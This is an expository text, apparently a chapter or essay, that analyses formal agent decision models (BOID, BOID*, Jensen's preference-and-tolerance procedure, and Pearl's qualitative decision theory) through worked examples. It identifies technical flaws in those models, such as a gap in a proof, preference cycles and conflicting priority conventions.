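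In the example where Alice has to go to work, her list is "stay at home ⊙ go to work", and a separate rule obliges her to go. The logic derives both an intention to stay at home and a social intention to go to work. As Governatori and colleagues say, the agent or its designer must then choose a policy on whether to comply. Their method works out what Alice would do under each policy.

Their definition of a social agent comes from a 2008 system by Governatori and Rotolo, in which such an agent never knowingly commits itself to anything forbidden. The agent must move down its list past every forbidden outcome, however trivial the prohibition is and however much worse the next outcome would be. If John were away and the law also forbade visits to the parents, the agent would watch a film. If every outcome on the list were forbidden, the agent would have no social intention at all. Because the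 definition only rules out knowing violations, a prohibition that the agent can't derive from its rules has no effect on its choice.

When the agent cannot rank two opposite goals, it adopts neither, whereas BOID would build an extension for each. The program therefore has only one set of conclusions to compute, and Governatori and colleagues prove that the time this takes grows in proportion to the size of the theory. The disadvantage is that an agent with two equally good options may pursue neither.

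The logic can also use a belief rule to extend an attitude from the rule's condition to its conclusion. If an agent wants to visit John and believes that visiting him means bringing chocolates, it also wants to bring chocolates. Without limits, this would lead to the dentist problem, in which an agent that intends to visit the dentist and believes the visit will hurt also intends to be in pain. Governatori and colleagues use the relations that rank rules and attitudes to prevent some of these conclusions, so an agent need not intend every side effect it expects.

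### Starting from the purpose of an action

A BOID extension contains side effects as well as goals, without distinguishing between them. In the extension where Alice stays at home and loses her job, for example, she wants to stay at home but merely expects to lose her job. *BOID\**, the 2022 revision by Pandžić and colleagues, separates goals from side effects by adding a second kind of rule.

An ordinary BOID rule leads from a situation to an action, as in "if a child is drowning, help". The new rules, which Pandžić and colleagues call abductive, lead from a purpose to what it requires, as in "in order to save a life, help". In BOID\*, all desire and obligation rules are abductive, while belief and intention rules can be of either kind.

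An example from Thomason illustrates the need for this. An agent wants decaffeinated coffee and believes it can have some only if some is available. If the designer writes this belief as an ordinary rule, "have decaf → decaf is available", the program adds the desire to its set and then derives that decaf is available. Giving beliefs priority does not help, because the belief rule becomes applicable only once the desire is in the set.

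Alice's rule j → w has the same form, since going to work is a condition of keeping her job. It causes no trouble because she can make the condition true by going, whereas the coffee drinker can't make decaf available by wanting it. BOID treats the two cases alike, but BOID\* can distinguish them.

The program reasons in two stages. The first, goal generation, uses only the agent's observations, beliefs and existing intentions. In the second, goal deliberation, the program works backwards from the agent's ultimate purposes through a chain of requirements. To have dinner, for instance, the agent has to buy pasta, and to buy pasta it has to go to the supermarket. The chain must continue until no rule can extend it, and it must not depend on a condition that the agent firmly believes to be false. If several chains compete, the program uses the priorities to choose between them.

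The program then revises the agent's intentions according to where the chain ends:

- If it ends in something the agent wants, intends or has an obligation to do, the agent forms a simple intention, such as going to the supermarket.
- If it ends in a condition the agent only has beliefs about, the intention is conditional: "if decaf is available, have decaf".
- If the agent firmly believes that a necessary condition is false, it drops any intention that depends on it. It can also form a negative intention: "if decaf is not available, do not have decaf".

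An intention can also lose to a more important one. Pandžić and colleagues adapt Horty's case of an agent who has promised to meet a friend for lunch and sees a drowning child on the way. The original BOID could handle this if the designer ranked "if a child is drowning, help" above "if you promised, meet your friend", but nothing in the rules would explain the ranking. In BOID\*, the designer ranks the purposes, with saving a life above keeping promises. Deliberation then produces the intention to help the child and lowers the priority of the intention to have lunch to 0.

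A programmer should check that last step, because the paper uses two conventions for priorities. In the drowning example, a higher number means a stronger rule, but the formal definition of goal generation applies the rule with the lowest number first. If all the other priorities were positive, a program that followed the definition literally would apply the lunch intention before any other rule, and the agent would leave the child in the water.

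Ranking purposes can take less work than ranking actions, because deciding once whether saving lives outranks keeping promises covers many situations. It also makes Alice's motives clearer. Her designer could write the rules "in order to keep her job, go to work" and "in order to rest, stay at home", and rank keeping the job above resting. Alice would then go to work for a reason of her own, even if her obligation to her employer ranked last.

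The ranking of purposes is still fixed, so a threat to Alice's job would outweigh her need for rest even if the threat were slight and she were exhausted. Pandžić and colleagues plan to replace the priorities with meta-rules, which could, for example, rank obligations above desires in some situations. The designer would then have to specify those situations.

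## Choosing by preference and by tolerable consequences

BOID and its revision both rely on a ranking of motives or purposes that the designer fixes in advance. Jensen's procedure doesn't use such a ranking. The agent instead compares its options by how much it prefers each one and how well it can tolerate what each normally leads to.

In the formulas below, F is the set of influences, C is the set of propositions the agent controls, and Bel is the set of its beliefs. Jensen counts a proposition as controllable if the agent can affect it directly or indirectly. Alice can lose her job by staying at home, so she controls whether she keeps it, unlike in Boutilier's simple model of action. Without this change, losing her job could never count as a consequence of her choice.

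### What each option normally leads to

To find the expected consequences of an option a, written EC(a), the agent supposes that it has carried out a and works out what would then normally be true:

1. It adds a to a copy of its beliefs. If a contradicts them, it changes them as little as possible to make room for a.
2. It finds the most normal worlds where the revised beliefs are true.
3. It collects every controllable proposition that is true in all of those worlds, and the negation of every controllable proposition that is false in all of them.

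Let C′ be the set of controllable propositions and their negations, and Bel ∗ a the revised beliefs. Then:

EC(a) = the conjunction of all c in C′ such that Bel ∗ a ⇒ c

This solves the problem Alice had in QDT, where she expected to lose her job whichever option she considered. In Jensen's procedure, she considers going to work by first supposing that she is there, which removes her belief that she is not at work and therefore her reason to expect dismissal.

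The consequences of an option also depend on what else the agent believes. Under Jensen's rules, Alice normally loses her job if she stays at home on a clear day, but not on a snowy one.

If an option has no known consequences, Jensen sets EC(a) to ⊤, a formula that is true in every world. By the definitions below, ⊤ is at least as tolerable as any other consequence, so an agent treats an option as safe when it knows nothing about its effects. Alice therefore can't tell whether her employer is lenient or her designer forgot to write the rule about dismissal.

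### Preferring options and tolerating side effects

The most preferred influences form the set Pref:

Pref = {a ∈ F : a ≤P b for every other b in F}

An option belongs to Pref if its best world is at least as good as the best world of every other option. In the worked example, Jensen first excludes all worlds that contradict the agent's beliefs, although the definition does not mention this step. The example needs it because Alice's best worlds all have clear weather, and if she included them on a snowy day, going to work and staying at home would tie. A designer should exclude only worlds that contradict beliefs about things the agent cannot change, as Boutilier does. Otherwise, an agent that believes it is at home would ignore every world where it goes to work.

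Jensen applies a lower standard to consequences because they are side effects, which the agent does not have to want. Someone who goes to the dentist, for instance, only has to tolerate the pain.

In QDT, a consequence is either tolerable or not, but sometimes none of the consequences is tolerable and the agent still has to choose. Jensen therefore defines relative tolerance, which compares two consequences x and y under a condition g:

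x ≤T(g) y = (T(x|g) ∧ ¬T(y|g)) ∨ ((T(x|g) ↔ T(y|g)) ∧ x ≤P y)

Here ↔ means "if and only if". If only one of the consequences is tolerable given g, it ranks higher. If both are tolerable, or neither is, ordinary preference determines the ranking. Jensen's formula also has a clause for equally preferred consequences, but x ≤P y already covers them.

The options with the most tolerable consequences form the set Tol:

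Tol = {a ∈ F : EC(a) ≤T(a∨b) EC(b) for every other b in F}

The condition a ∨ b limits the test of tolerance to worlds where the agent takes at least one of the two options. Suppose Alice can drive, which means paying for parking, or take the bus, which means getting home late. In her favourite world she is on holiday, does neither, and gets home late from a party. Her next choice is to drive and pay, and her last is to take the bus. By ordinary preference, "gets home late" ranks above "pays for parking" because it is true in her favourite world. But among the worlds where she drives or takes the bus, she pays for parking in the best one. Paying is therefore tolerable and getting home late is not, so Alice drives.

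If the options are opposites, the condition has no effect, because Alice always either goes to work or doesn't. A consequence is then tolerable if it is true in at least one of the best remaining worlds, which also means it is preferred, in the ordinary sense, to every intolerable consequence. Relative tolerance and preference therefore rank the consequences in the same order, and side effects are no longer held to a lower standard. Jensen's own example, an agent that prefers to stay at home but might tolerate going to work, fits the everyday meaning of "tolerate" but not the formula.

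### Four ways to combine the two sets

Pref and Tol can disagree, so the procedure needs a rule for combining them. Jensen considers four:

- Preference first: the agent chooses from Pref, and uses Tol only if Pref contains several options.
- Tolerance first: the agent chooses from Tol, and uses Pref only if Tol contains several options.
- Union: the agent may choose anything that is in either set.
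- Intersection: the agent may choose only what is in both sets.

The table shows what each rule returns in two small cases.

| Rule | Pref = {a}, Tol = {b} | Pref = {a, b}, Tol = {b, c} |
|---|---|---|
| Preference first | {a} | {b} |
| Tolerance first | {b} | {b} |
| Union | {a, b} | {a, b, c} |
| Intersection | Nothing | {b} |
| Intersection, or Tol if that is empty | {b} | {b} |

Jensen rejects preference first because the agent might choose something it likes that has intolerable consequences. The union has the same problem, and it also lets the agent choose something tolerable that it doesn't want. The intersection avoids both problems but can be empty, as in the first case. Jensen then falls back on Tol, which gives the rule in the last row:

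Dec = Tol ∩ Pref if that set is not empty, and otherwise Dec = Tol

Jensen prefers this rule to the first two because it takes both sets into account in every situation. But Dec is always a subset of Tol, so if Tol contains only one option, the agent has to choose it, however little it likes that option. The rule therefore puts tolerance first and uses preference to break ties, which is why the last row of the table matches the second.

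Jensen's rule is also a weak tie-breaker. Suppose Tol = {b, c}, Pref = {a}, and the agent prefers b to c. A full tie-breaker would select b, but Jensen's rule returns both b and c because neither is in Pref. The agent may then pick c, although b is just as tolerable and the agent prefers it.

Jensen calls Tol the safest choice when the sets do not overlap, since an option in Tol will at least not lead to an intolerable state. This is true only if some option has tolerable consequences. If none does, Tol contains the least bad options, and the agent chooses one of those.

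### Alice's two decisions

The table shows how Alice decides in the full version of the example, using the orderings that Jensen's algorithm generated. As before, w stands for going to work.

| | Snowy day | Clear day |
|---|---|---|
| Going to work normally means | Keeping her job | Keeping her job and working a full day |
| Staying at home normally means | Keeping her job | Losing her job |
| Pref | {¬w} | {w, ¬w} |
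| Tol | {w, ¬w} | {w} |
| Dec | {¬w} | {w} |

When it snows, Alice's best world is one where she stays at home and keeps her job, so only staying at home is in Pref. She would keep her job either way, so both options are equally tolerable, and she stays at home.

On a clear day, the two best worlds for Alice are the one where she goes to work and leaves early and the one where she stays at home and keeps her job, so going to work and staying at home are both in Pref. But staying at home normally leads to dismissal, which happens in neither of these worlds, so only going to work is in Tol, and Alice goes to work.

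*On Programming Organization-Aware Agents* (Jensen, 2013) describes an agent that violates its obligation in some cases and ignores its desire in others. Alice's two decisions are weak evidence for this, because neither involves a conflict between a duty that applies to her and a preference in her ranking. When she stays at home in the snow, nobody expects her to be at work. When she goes to work on a clear day, she gives up nothing she prefers, because she ranks going to work and staying at home equally.

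### When preference came first

In the 2012 version of the procedure, Jensen put preference first. The model kept desires and obligations in separate sets and merged them to get the influences. An option a was then in Dec if, for every other option b, one of these was true:

- a <P b, meaning that the agent strictly prefers a to b;
- a ≈P b and EC(a) ≤T(a∨b) EC(b), meaning that the agent likes them equally and the consequences of a are at least as tolerable.

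The agent thus considered consequences only when its preferences were tied. Jensen still described this rule in a workshop talk in May 2013, but the published chapter replaced it with the intersection.

The published example does not show why the change matters, because both rules give the same decision in each of its two cases. On a snowy day, the older rule selects staying at home by preference alone. On a clear day, the options tie, so the threat of dismissal determines the choice.

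The two rules give different results if Alice also prefers to stay at home on clear days. Suppose she ranks being at home with her job first, being at work with her job second, and being at home without a job third. Pref is then {¬w} and Tol is {w}. Under the 2012 rule, she stays at home and loses her job, because consequences play no part in the decision. Under the published rule, the intersection of Pref and Tol is empty, so she falls back on Tol and goes to work. Jensen uses this case against fixed agent types, and only the published rule handles it.

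But tolerance first has its own fault, which appears when the side effect is minor. Suppose Alice is deciding whether to see a dentist. She ranks a painless visit first, a painful visit second, and a day with neither a visit nor pain third. Visits normally hurt, and staying away normally doesn't. Pref contains only the visit. The expected consequence of a visit is pain, which is intolerable because it is absent from her best world. The expected consequence of staying away is no pain, which is tolerable. Tol therefore contains only staying away, so under the published rule she stays away, even though she prefers the painful visit she would expect to a painless day without one. Under the 2012 rule, she would have gone to the dentist.

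The procedure fails here because it compares an option's side effects separately from the option itself. Alice can get the treatment only with the pain, but "no pain" looks better than "pain" when the two are compared without the treatment.

### Leaving an option out of its own consequences

A literal reading of the definition of EC would correct this. If the agent controls whether it goes to the dentist, then "goes to the dentist" is in C′. It is also true in every world where the agent goes, so it should be one of the expected consequences of going. Likewise, w should be in EC(w). But when Jensen works through the clear day, the consequences listed for going to work and staying at home omit the option itself. They also include the weather, which the definition excludes, but this does not affect the result.

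If the designer follows the definition and includes the option, Alice compares "a visit and pain" with "no visit and no pain". Neither is true in her best world, so she chooses by ordinary preference and goes to the dentist. In the example where she prefers to stay at home on clear days, she compares "at work with a job" with "at home without one", and goes to work. In both cases, she gets the outcome she ranks higher.

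The literal reading changes one of the published decisions. On a clear day, Alice expects a full day if she goes to work, because people normally don't leave early. A full day at work is not one of her best worlds, and neither is being at home without a job. Both are intolerable, so the choice depends on preference, but Jensen's algorithm puts them on the same level. Tol then contains both options, and so does Dec.

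| Rule | Original Alice, clear day | Alice who prefers home on clear days | Alice and the dentist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 version | Goes to work | Stays at home, loses her job | Goes |
| Published decisions, option left out | Goes to work | Goes to work | Stays away |
| Literal definition, option included | Either | Goes to work | Goes |

The tie in the last row comes from Alice's stated preferences, which include keeping her job and leaving early but do not rank a full day at work above dismissal. System Z and rule counting also put the two worlds on the same level. If her designer ranked the full day above dismissal, she would go to work under the literal definition as well. Including the option therefore seems better, provided that the designer ranks the outcomes the agent expects and not only the best ones.

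### Obligations that count only through sanctions

In Jensen's procedure, an obligation can affect the choice in two ways, through the sanction the agent expects for violating it and by adding an option to the list. Without her obligation, Alice's only influence would be to stay at home, and the procedure would return that option.

The rule that people normally go to work doesn't affect Alice's decision in either kind of weather. The agent works out what is normal given that she goes to work, and separately what is normal given that she doesn't, so it never matters which of the two is more normal. On a clear day, she goes to work because of the rule about dismissal.

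Without the dismissal rule, the two options tie on a clear day, as they did in the four-world example. If Alice liked staying at home even slightly better, she would stay there. Her obligation would still be on the list of influences, but she would face no penalty for breaking it.

The published rules include an unenforced expectation that employees do not leave early. On a clear day at work, Alice might have two influences, leaving early and staying until the end. She prefers to leave early, so Pref contains only that option. She keeps her job either way, so Tol contains both, and she leaves early. Jensen gives leaving early as an example of behaviour that does not get her dismissed, and the later paper allows her to leave early if she tolerates the consequences. If her contract required her to stay until five, the result would be the same unless the designer also added a penalty.

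A sanction also has no effect on an agent that doesn't mind it. If the designer removed Alice's preference for keeping her job, dismissal would be tolerable, and on a clear day she could go to work or stay at home. Jensen, Dignum and Villadsen (2017), in *A Framework for Organization-Aware Agents*, note that when organisations let agents break rules and then punish them, nothing guarantees that the sanctions will affect an agent's behaviour, even if one follows every violation. They also argue that an agent that does not understand the sanctions has no way to decide whether to violate an obligation. That is true if sanctions are the agent's only reason to comply, but a person can often keep a promise without first finding out the penalty for breaking it.

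### Adding a preference for compliance

The designer can make a duty count without a sanction by adding a preference for compliance, such as "if it is not snowing, Alice prefers to go to work". On a day with no snow and no threat of dismissal, both options would be tolerable but only going to work would be in Pref, so Alice would go to work without being afraid.

This works, but it gives up two of the procedure's advantages. One is that the procedure keeps obligations separate from desires. The new rule detaches Alice's obligation from the reason for it, just as storing "pay the bill" as a desire did. If her employer gave her the day off, she would still prefer to go to work until somebody changed the rule.

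A designer can keep the connection by adding a proposition v, "Alice has broken a duty", and a preference for ¬v. If staying at home breaks a duty only when the duty applies, then v is not a consequence of staying at home on a day off, and the preference can stay the same. Jensen and colleagues already treat violations as separate facts, whether or not a sanction follows. In their example, a library user who fails to return a book by the deadline has violated an obligation, and the violation can trigger a new obligation to pay a fine.

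The other advantage is that the designer does not have to decide beforehand whether duty or desire comes first, except when a duty carries no sanction. Suppose that Alice would like to stay at home on a clear day and that nobody will punish her if she does. If only work and the duty matter, two worlds are left: one where she is at home and has broken her duty, and one where she is at work and has kept it. Whichever the designer ranks higher determines both Pref and Tol, and therefore what she does, so the designer has settled the conflict before Alice starts to deliberate. The designer can still rank the worlds differently for different duties, which is more flexible than a single agent type.

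## Ties, cycles and cases with no decision

A designer who does not want to settle Alice's conflict in advance could put the two worlds on the same level. Both options are then in Dec, and Jensen lets the agent pick either. This is fine if Alice doesn't mind which she does, but options can also tie because she is torn between them, or because nobody wrote the rule that would separate them. With three options, Dec can also be empty. Jensen claims to prove that it always contains at least one option, but the proof has a gap.

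### Indifferent or unable to compare

An agent is indifferent between two options if it ranks them on the same level. The options are incomparable if the agent has no ranking between them at all. Jensen's definition of "equally preferred", ≈P, covers both cases:

a ≈P b = (a ≤P b ∧ b ≤P a) ∨ (¬(a ≤P b) ∧ ¬(b ≤P a))

The second half, which describes incomparability, is never true in Jensen's models. If a is not at least as preferred as b, then some b-world has no a-world at least as good as it. Because the ranking is connected, that b-world is better than every a-world, so b is at least as preferred as a.

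The second half would matter if a designer dropped connectedness, for example to record that Alice cannot compare her duty to her employer with her promise to her sister. Pref contains only options that are at least as preferred as every rival, so it is empty if her only two options are incomparable. Relative tolerance uses ≈P, which treats incomparable consequences as equal, so if the consequences are incomparable too, Tol contains both options. Jensen's fallback then returns both, as it would for an agent that was indifferent between them.

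Philosophers tell the two cases apart with the small-improvement test. Suppose Alice cannot choose between going to work and staying with her sister's sick child, and her employer then offers a free lunch to everyone who comes in. The lunch makes going to work slightly better, so she should now prefer it if the original options were equal. If she still cannot choose, they were not equal.

The idea behind the test already appears in the first of Halldén's two theories of "better". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, two things are equally good in that theory only if they compare in the same way with every third thing. An undecided Alice's two options fail this condition, because going to work with a free lunch is better than going to work without one but not better than staying with the child.

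In a connected ranking, the lunch always breaks the tie, so the designer has to test the person whose preferences the ranking represents. The result is not conclusive, because someone who remains undecided may have a definite preference they haven't worked out yet, or the lunch may be too small for them to notice.

Other ties come from missing rules. For example, Alice's published ordering ties a full day at work with dismissal, but she would presumably choose the full day immediately if her designer asked her.

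### What to do with a tie

The simplest policy is to choose at random. This suits an indifferent agent that decides once, but an agent that reconsiders along the way may keep changing direction. If Alice tosses a coin at home and again at each of three bus stops, the chance that all four tosses agree is one in eight.

Random choice can do more harm if the options are incomparable than if they are equal. Suppose Alice is on her way to work, where lunch is free until one o'clock. She cannot compare going to work with staying with the child, so she tosses a coin and turns back. After lunch is over she reconsiders, still cannot compare the two, and tosses a coin that sends her to work. She ends up there without the free lunch she would have had if she had kept going the first time. If she had ranked staying with the child equal to work with lunch, she would have ranked it above work without lunch,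 and she would have stayed.

An agent avoids this by keeping its current intention as long as that intention is in Dec. Jensen's model has no intentions, so a programmer would have to add this policy. The policy also favors whichever option the agent happened to adopt first, and being adopted first is a poor reason to prefer one duty to another.

The agent can also ask somebody what to do. Asking is most useful when a rule is missing, because the designer can store the answer as a new rule. If the agent is indifferent between the options, asking wastes time. If two duties conflict, the answer may depend on whom the agent asks, since Alice's employer and her sister would probably disagree.

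A programmer may also break ties unintentionally by having the program take the first option in the list. If the list always starts with obligations, the agent is social whenever there is a tie, even though Jensen's procedure was meant to make agent types like "social" unnecessary.

The cause of the tie also matters after the choice. If Alice is torn between two duties, she will break one whatever she does and should then ring either the office or her sister. Dec does not show this, so the program needs a separate record of the duties.

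### Three options and no decision

Jensen's proof that Dec is never empty relies on the lemma that, under a single condition, at least one of two consequences must be at least as tolerable as the other. The lemma is correct, and it guarantees a decision when there are only two options, as in Alice's choice between work and home.

For larger sets, Jensen argues that if an option is not in Tol, some rival has more tolerable consequences and is therefore in Tol. But the rival has won only that one comparison, and to be in Tol it has to win or draw against every other option.

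An example, which is not in Jensen's paper, shows how this can fail. On Saturday evening Alice wants to see a film, a friend has asked her to come to a concert, and she is obliged to attend a staff dinner. She can do only one. Her choice affects whether she spends the evening with Xavier, Yara or Zoe.

| Option | Best company there | Expected company there |
|---|---|---|
| Film | Zoe | Xavier |
| Dinner | Xavier | Yara |
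| Concert | Yara | Zoe |

Alice likes the three combinations of event and best company equally. She also likes the three expected combinations equally, but less than the first three. All other combinations rank last in both orderings. The side effects are the people she meets, and as in Jensen's worked example, an option is not one of its own consequences. The comparisons are as follows:

1. **Film and dinner.** The best worlds are the film with Zoe and the dinner with Xavier. Alice expects to meet Xavier at the film, and he is in one of these worlds, so that consequence is tolerable. She expects to meet Yara at the dinner, and Yara is in neither. The film wins.
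2. **Dinner and concert.** The best worlds are the dinner with Xavier and the concert with Yara. Meeting Yara, which she expects at the dinner, is tolerable. Meeting Zoe, which she expects at the concert, is not. The dinner wins.
3. **Concert and film.** The best worlds are the concert with Yara and the film with Zoe. Meeting Zoe is tolerable and meeting Xavier is not. The concert wins.

Each of the three options loses to another, so Tol is empty. Pref contains all three, but its intersection with Tol is empty, so Dec falls back to Tol and is empty too.

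The reason for each win is also strange. The film beats the dinner because Alice would like to meet Xavier, even though she would like to meet him at the dinner. The procedure treats meeting him as separate from the dinner and counts it in the film's favor.

Jensen's algorithm can produce these orderings from simple rules. One preference rule for "the film with Zoe, the dinner with Xavier or the concert with Yara" puts the three favourites on the same level, and three more rules state whom Alice normally meets at each event. If the designer writes three separate preference rules instead, they have equal scores, so the program applies them in an arbitrary order and puts the favourites on different levels. The cycle disappears, but the order of the rules determines where Alice goes. She sees the film if the program applies the film rule first, the dinner rule second and the concert rule last,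 but goes to the dinner if it swaps the first two.

Jensen also claimed in the workshop talk of May 2013 that the agent can always decide, although the procedure then put preference first. The same example refutes that claim, because the agent prefers the three options equally and so has to compare their consequences.

An agent that considered only two options at a time could always choose between them, but it might never settle on one. Alice would give up the dinner for the film, the film for the concert, and the concert for the dinner, just as majority votes between three candidates can form a cycle. If she had to pay for a new ticket each time, she would lose money and end up where she started.

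### Using one condition for every comparison

The cycle arises because Jensen's procedure compares each pair of options over a different set of worlds. It compares the film and the dinner among worlds where Alice goes to one of those two, and the dinner and the concert among a different set. Under any single condition, relative tolerance sorts consequences first by whether they are tolerable and then by preference. This ordering is transitive, so some option must come top.

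A designer could therefore replace the condition a ∨ b with one that covers all the options. In the example, meeting Xavier, Yara or Zoe would then be tolerable, since each meeting happens in one of the three best worlds. The three consequences are also equally preferred, so Dec contains all three options. That seems right, because Alice likes the three evenings she expects equally.

But under this repair, an option that Alice does not choose can affect her decision. In the earlier parking example, she drives and pays for parking instead of taking the bus and getting home late, although in her favourite world she has the day off and gets home late from a party.

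Suppose she now also considers taking the day off, which would normally lead to her losing her job. Under the common condition, her favourite world becomes the standard for every option. In that world she gets home late and doesn't pay for parking, so the consequences of taking the bus are tolerable, but those of driving are not, and neither is losing her job. She therefore takes the bus, although she would rather drive and isn't going to take the day off.

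Under Jensen's original condition, she would still drive. A common condition prevents cycles, but it brings back the problem that the separate conditions avoid.

### Counting an option among its own consequences

The other repair is the literal reading of Jensen's definition, which counts an option among its own expected consequences. If the designer includes the option, relative tolerance becomes an ordinary ranking. Call a together with everything the agent expects to follow from it the expected outcome of a. For any two options a and b:

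1. Every world that fits the expected outcome of a is a world where a is true, so it belongs to the group where a or b is true. The same holds for b.
2. An expected outcome is tolerable only if it is true in one of the best worlds in that group.
3. If the expected outcome of a is tolerable and that of b is not, the best world that fits the first is better than the best world that fits the second.
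4. If both are tolerable, or neither is, Jensen's formula compares the best worlds directly.

Relative tolerance therefore always agrees with a ranking of options by the best world that fits each option's expected outcome. This ranking does not depend on which other options are available, and it cannot contain a cycle. On Saturday evening, the expected outcomes are the film with Xavier, the dinner with Yara and the concert with Zoe. These outcomes are on the same level, so Alice may choose any of them.

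The ranking makes the test of tolerance redundant, so a designer who adopted the ranking could delete the test and compare expected outcomes by preference alone. But Jensen introduced tolerance so that the agent could hold side effects to a lower standard than the options themselves, and without the test it would no longer do so.

The repair also makes Alice's decision on a clear day depend on the order in which the program applies her rules "not fired" and "no snow", which have equal scores.

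| Rule applied first | Option left out of its consequences | Option included |
|---|---|---|
| "Not fired" | Goes to work | Either |
| "No snow" | Goes to work | Stays at home and loses her job |

The first row has "either" because a full day at work and losing her job are tied. In the second ordering, losing her job on a clear day is on the second level and a full day at work is at the bottom, so she stays at home. On a snowy day she stays at home and keeps her job in every version.

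Alice reaches the decisions in the left-hand column by the same faulty reasoning that ranked the film above the dinner, even though they look better. If she goes to work, she expects to keep her job and not to leave early. Both are true in one of her best worlds, but she is at home in that world. In her best world at work, she leaves early. Going to work therefore counts as tolerable because staying at home and keeping her job would be so pleasant.

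It is safer to include the option and correct the preferences. Adding the rule "if Alice works a full day or loses her job, she prefers not to lose her job" is enough. This rule scores 8, so the algorithm applies it before her other rules. It keeps the worlds where she has lost her job ranked below those where she works a full day, and the program still accepts her four original rules. Alice then goes to work on a clear day, whether "not fired" or "no snow" comes first, and still stays at home in the snow.

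Both readings leave another problem unsolved, because the expected consequences are a list of separate facts. Suppose Alice's manager normally either fines her or gives her a warning when she arrives late, but she doesn't know which to expect. The fine occurs in only some of the most normal worlds, and so does the warning, so neither is on the list. Alice evaluates lateness by the best world that fits the list, and if it is at all possible to get away with being late, she gets neither punishment in that world. She ignores a nearly certain punishment because she can't tell which one it will be. The agent's designer could add a proposition "Alice is punished" that covers both, or have the program compare the most normal worlds directly.

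### Options the agent never takes

Decision theorists usually require that an agent who would choose an option from a list still choose it when other options are removed. The economist Amartya Sen called this property alpha. Jensen's procedure can violate it even when there is no cycle, because of the way it falls back on Tol.

Suppose Alice can get to work by car or by bus. She would arrive dry either way, so both options are in Tol, but she prefers the car, so only the car is in Pref and Dec. Now suppose she can also take a motorbike. A dry ride on it would be her favourite way to travel, but she would normally get soaked. Pref now contains only the motorbike, and Tol contains only the car and the bus. The two sets don't overlap, so Dec equals Tol, and the bus becomes an acceptable choice even though the car is still available and Alice still prefers it to the bus.

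A full tie-breaker, which chooses the most preferred options within Tol, would select the car whether or not the motorbike was on the list.

This does not help with the cycle on Saturday evening. Whichever of the three events Alice chose, another would beat it when only those two were available. As long as those pairwise results stand, every choice from the three violates property alpha. The designer has to change the comparisons, for example by including the option in its consequences.

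Some choices do reasonably depend on what else is available. In an example of Sen's, a polite guest takes an apple from a bowl that holds two, but leaves the apple if it is the last one. Duties often work this way. Alice may be right to miss work if nobody else can look after the child, and wrong to do so if a neighbour has offered. Her designer can represent this in her beliefs and expectations by making an unnecessary breach of duty one of the consequences of staying at home when a neighbour is free. The choice then changes for a reason the designer can inspect, which is not true of the change the motorbike caused.

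Jensen's later work doesn't repair the procedure. In November 2013, Jensen listed two pieces of future work: making consequences more expressive and connecting the procedure to AORTA, a component that lets agents reason about the organisations they belong to. But the full account of AORTA by Jensen and colleagues does not use Pref or Tol. Instead, a programmer writes rules that match options to actions, and if several rules apply, the agent chooses one arbitrarily. If none applies, it performs a "no-op", an action that changes nothing, which for Alice at seven in the morning means staying at home. An AORTA agent therefore always has a defined next step.

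## Weighing desires and obligations on one scale

Jensen's procedure evaluates an option by what normally follows from it, so it leaves out unlikely outcomes, however bad. In Boutilier's freeway example, an agent using this procedure expects to reach the other side. It therefore compares only arriving early with arriving late, and runs across to save five minutes.

Ranking death at the bottom doesn't help, because the runner survives in all the most normal worlds. Comparing worst outcomes would make the agent too cautious, and it might never cross even a quiet lane. The agent has to weigh how unlikely an accident is against how much worse it is than a delay. Suppose that death is a million times as bad as a five-minute delay. If one runner in a thousand dies, the expected harm from running equals a thousand delays. If one in ten million dies, it equals a tenth of a delay, and running is reasonable.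 Two separate rankings can't distinguish these cases, because death is both abnormal and terrible in each, so the agent needs to put likelihood and value on one scale.

### Rough magnitudes for likelihood and value

*From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory*, which Judea Pearl presented in 1993, provides a common scale that doesn't require exact probabilities or utilities. Every possible world has a surprise rank, which is 0 for serious possibilities and higher for more surprising worlds. It also has a utility rank, which can be positive, negative or zero. Both ranks serve as exponents for the same small number ε. A world with surprise rank k has a probability of about εᵏ, and a world with utility rank i or −i has a utility of about 1/εⁱ or −1/εⁱ.

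Pearl treats ε as infinitesimal, but if it were 0.01, surprise rank 1 would mean about one chance in a hundred, and utility rank 1 would mean about a hundred units. To multiply a probability by a utility, the agent subtracts the surprise rank from the size of the utility rank and keeps the utility's sign. A disaster of utility rank −3 and surprise rank 2 therefore counts as much as a certain loss of utility rank −1.

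For each option, the agent calculates two numbers, n⁺ and n⁻. To get n⁺, it subtracts each good outcome's surprise rank from its utility rank and keeps the highest result, or 0 if none is positive. It calculates n⁻ the same way for bad outcomes, using how bad each outcome is in place of its utility rank. The option's rank is n⁺ − n⁻, but if the two are equal and above zero, the rank is ambiguous.

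Suppose that being hit on the freeway has utility rank −3 and surprise rank 2, and that staying on the near side has rank 0.

| Reason for crossing | Utility rank if it succeeds | n⁺ | n⁻ | Rank of running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To save five minutes | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| To reach a job interview | 1 | 1 | 1 | Ambiguous |
| To rescue a child | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The agent no longer runs to save five minutes, but it does run to rescue a child. In a simpler version with three levels of utility, Pearl ranks ambiguous options as low as disasters. He does this because people often say "ought" to steer someone away from a gamble, as when they recommend a safer investment. He accepts that other attitudes to risk are legitimate.

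The formula n⁺ − n⁻ can misrank options when there are more than three levels. Suppose one option has n⁺ = 3 and n⁻ = 2, and another has n⁺ = 2 and n⁻ = 0. The formula scores them 1 and 2, so the second wins. But with ε = 0.01, the first is worth about 1,000,000 − 10,000 units and the second only about 10,000. When n⁺ and n⁻ differ, the larger should almost entirely determine the score, so a programmer should use the larger, with its sign, instead of the difference.

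Pearl then defines "you ought to do A, given C" as true when doing A, after observing C, has a higher rank than leaving things as they are. In Boutilier's umbrella example, suppose rain is a serious possibility on a cloudy day, being caught in it without an umbrella has rank −1, and everything else has rank 0. Taking the umbrella has rank 0 and leaving things as they are has rank −1, so the agent ought to take it. Pearl's agent reaches this conclusion as long as rain would not be a surprise, whereas Boutilier's agent needs a rule that clouds normally bring rain.

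The same test implies that an agent without an umbrella ought to stop the rain. Pearl calls this advice useless and uses the causal part of the model, a network of arrows from causes to effects, to record what the agent can control. The network also lets the agent distinguish making something true from finding it true. In an example from *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory*, a robot complains that a room is dark, and a second robot advises it to push the light switch up. When the first replies that the switch is already up, the second advises it to push the switch down. The advice reverses because a switch that is up in a dark room is probably wired the wrong way round. Moving the switch changes the light but not the wiring, so pushing it down should turn the light on.

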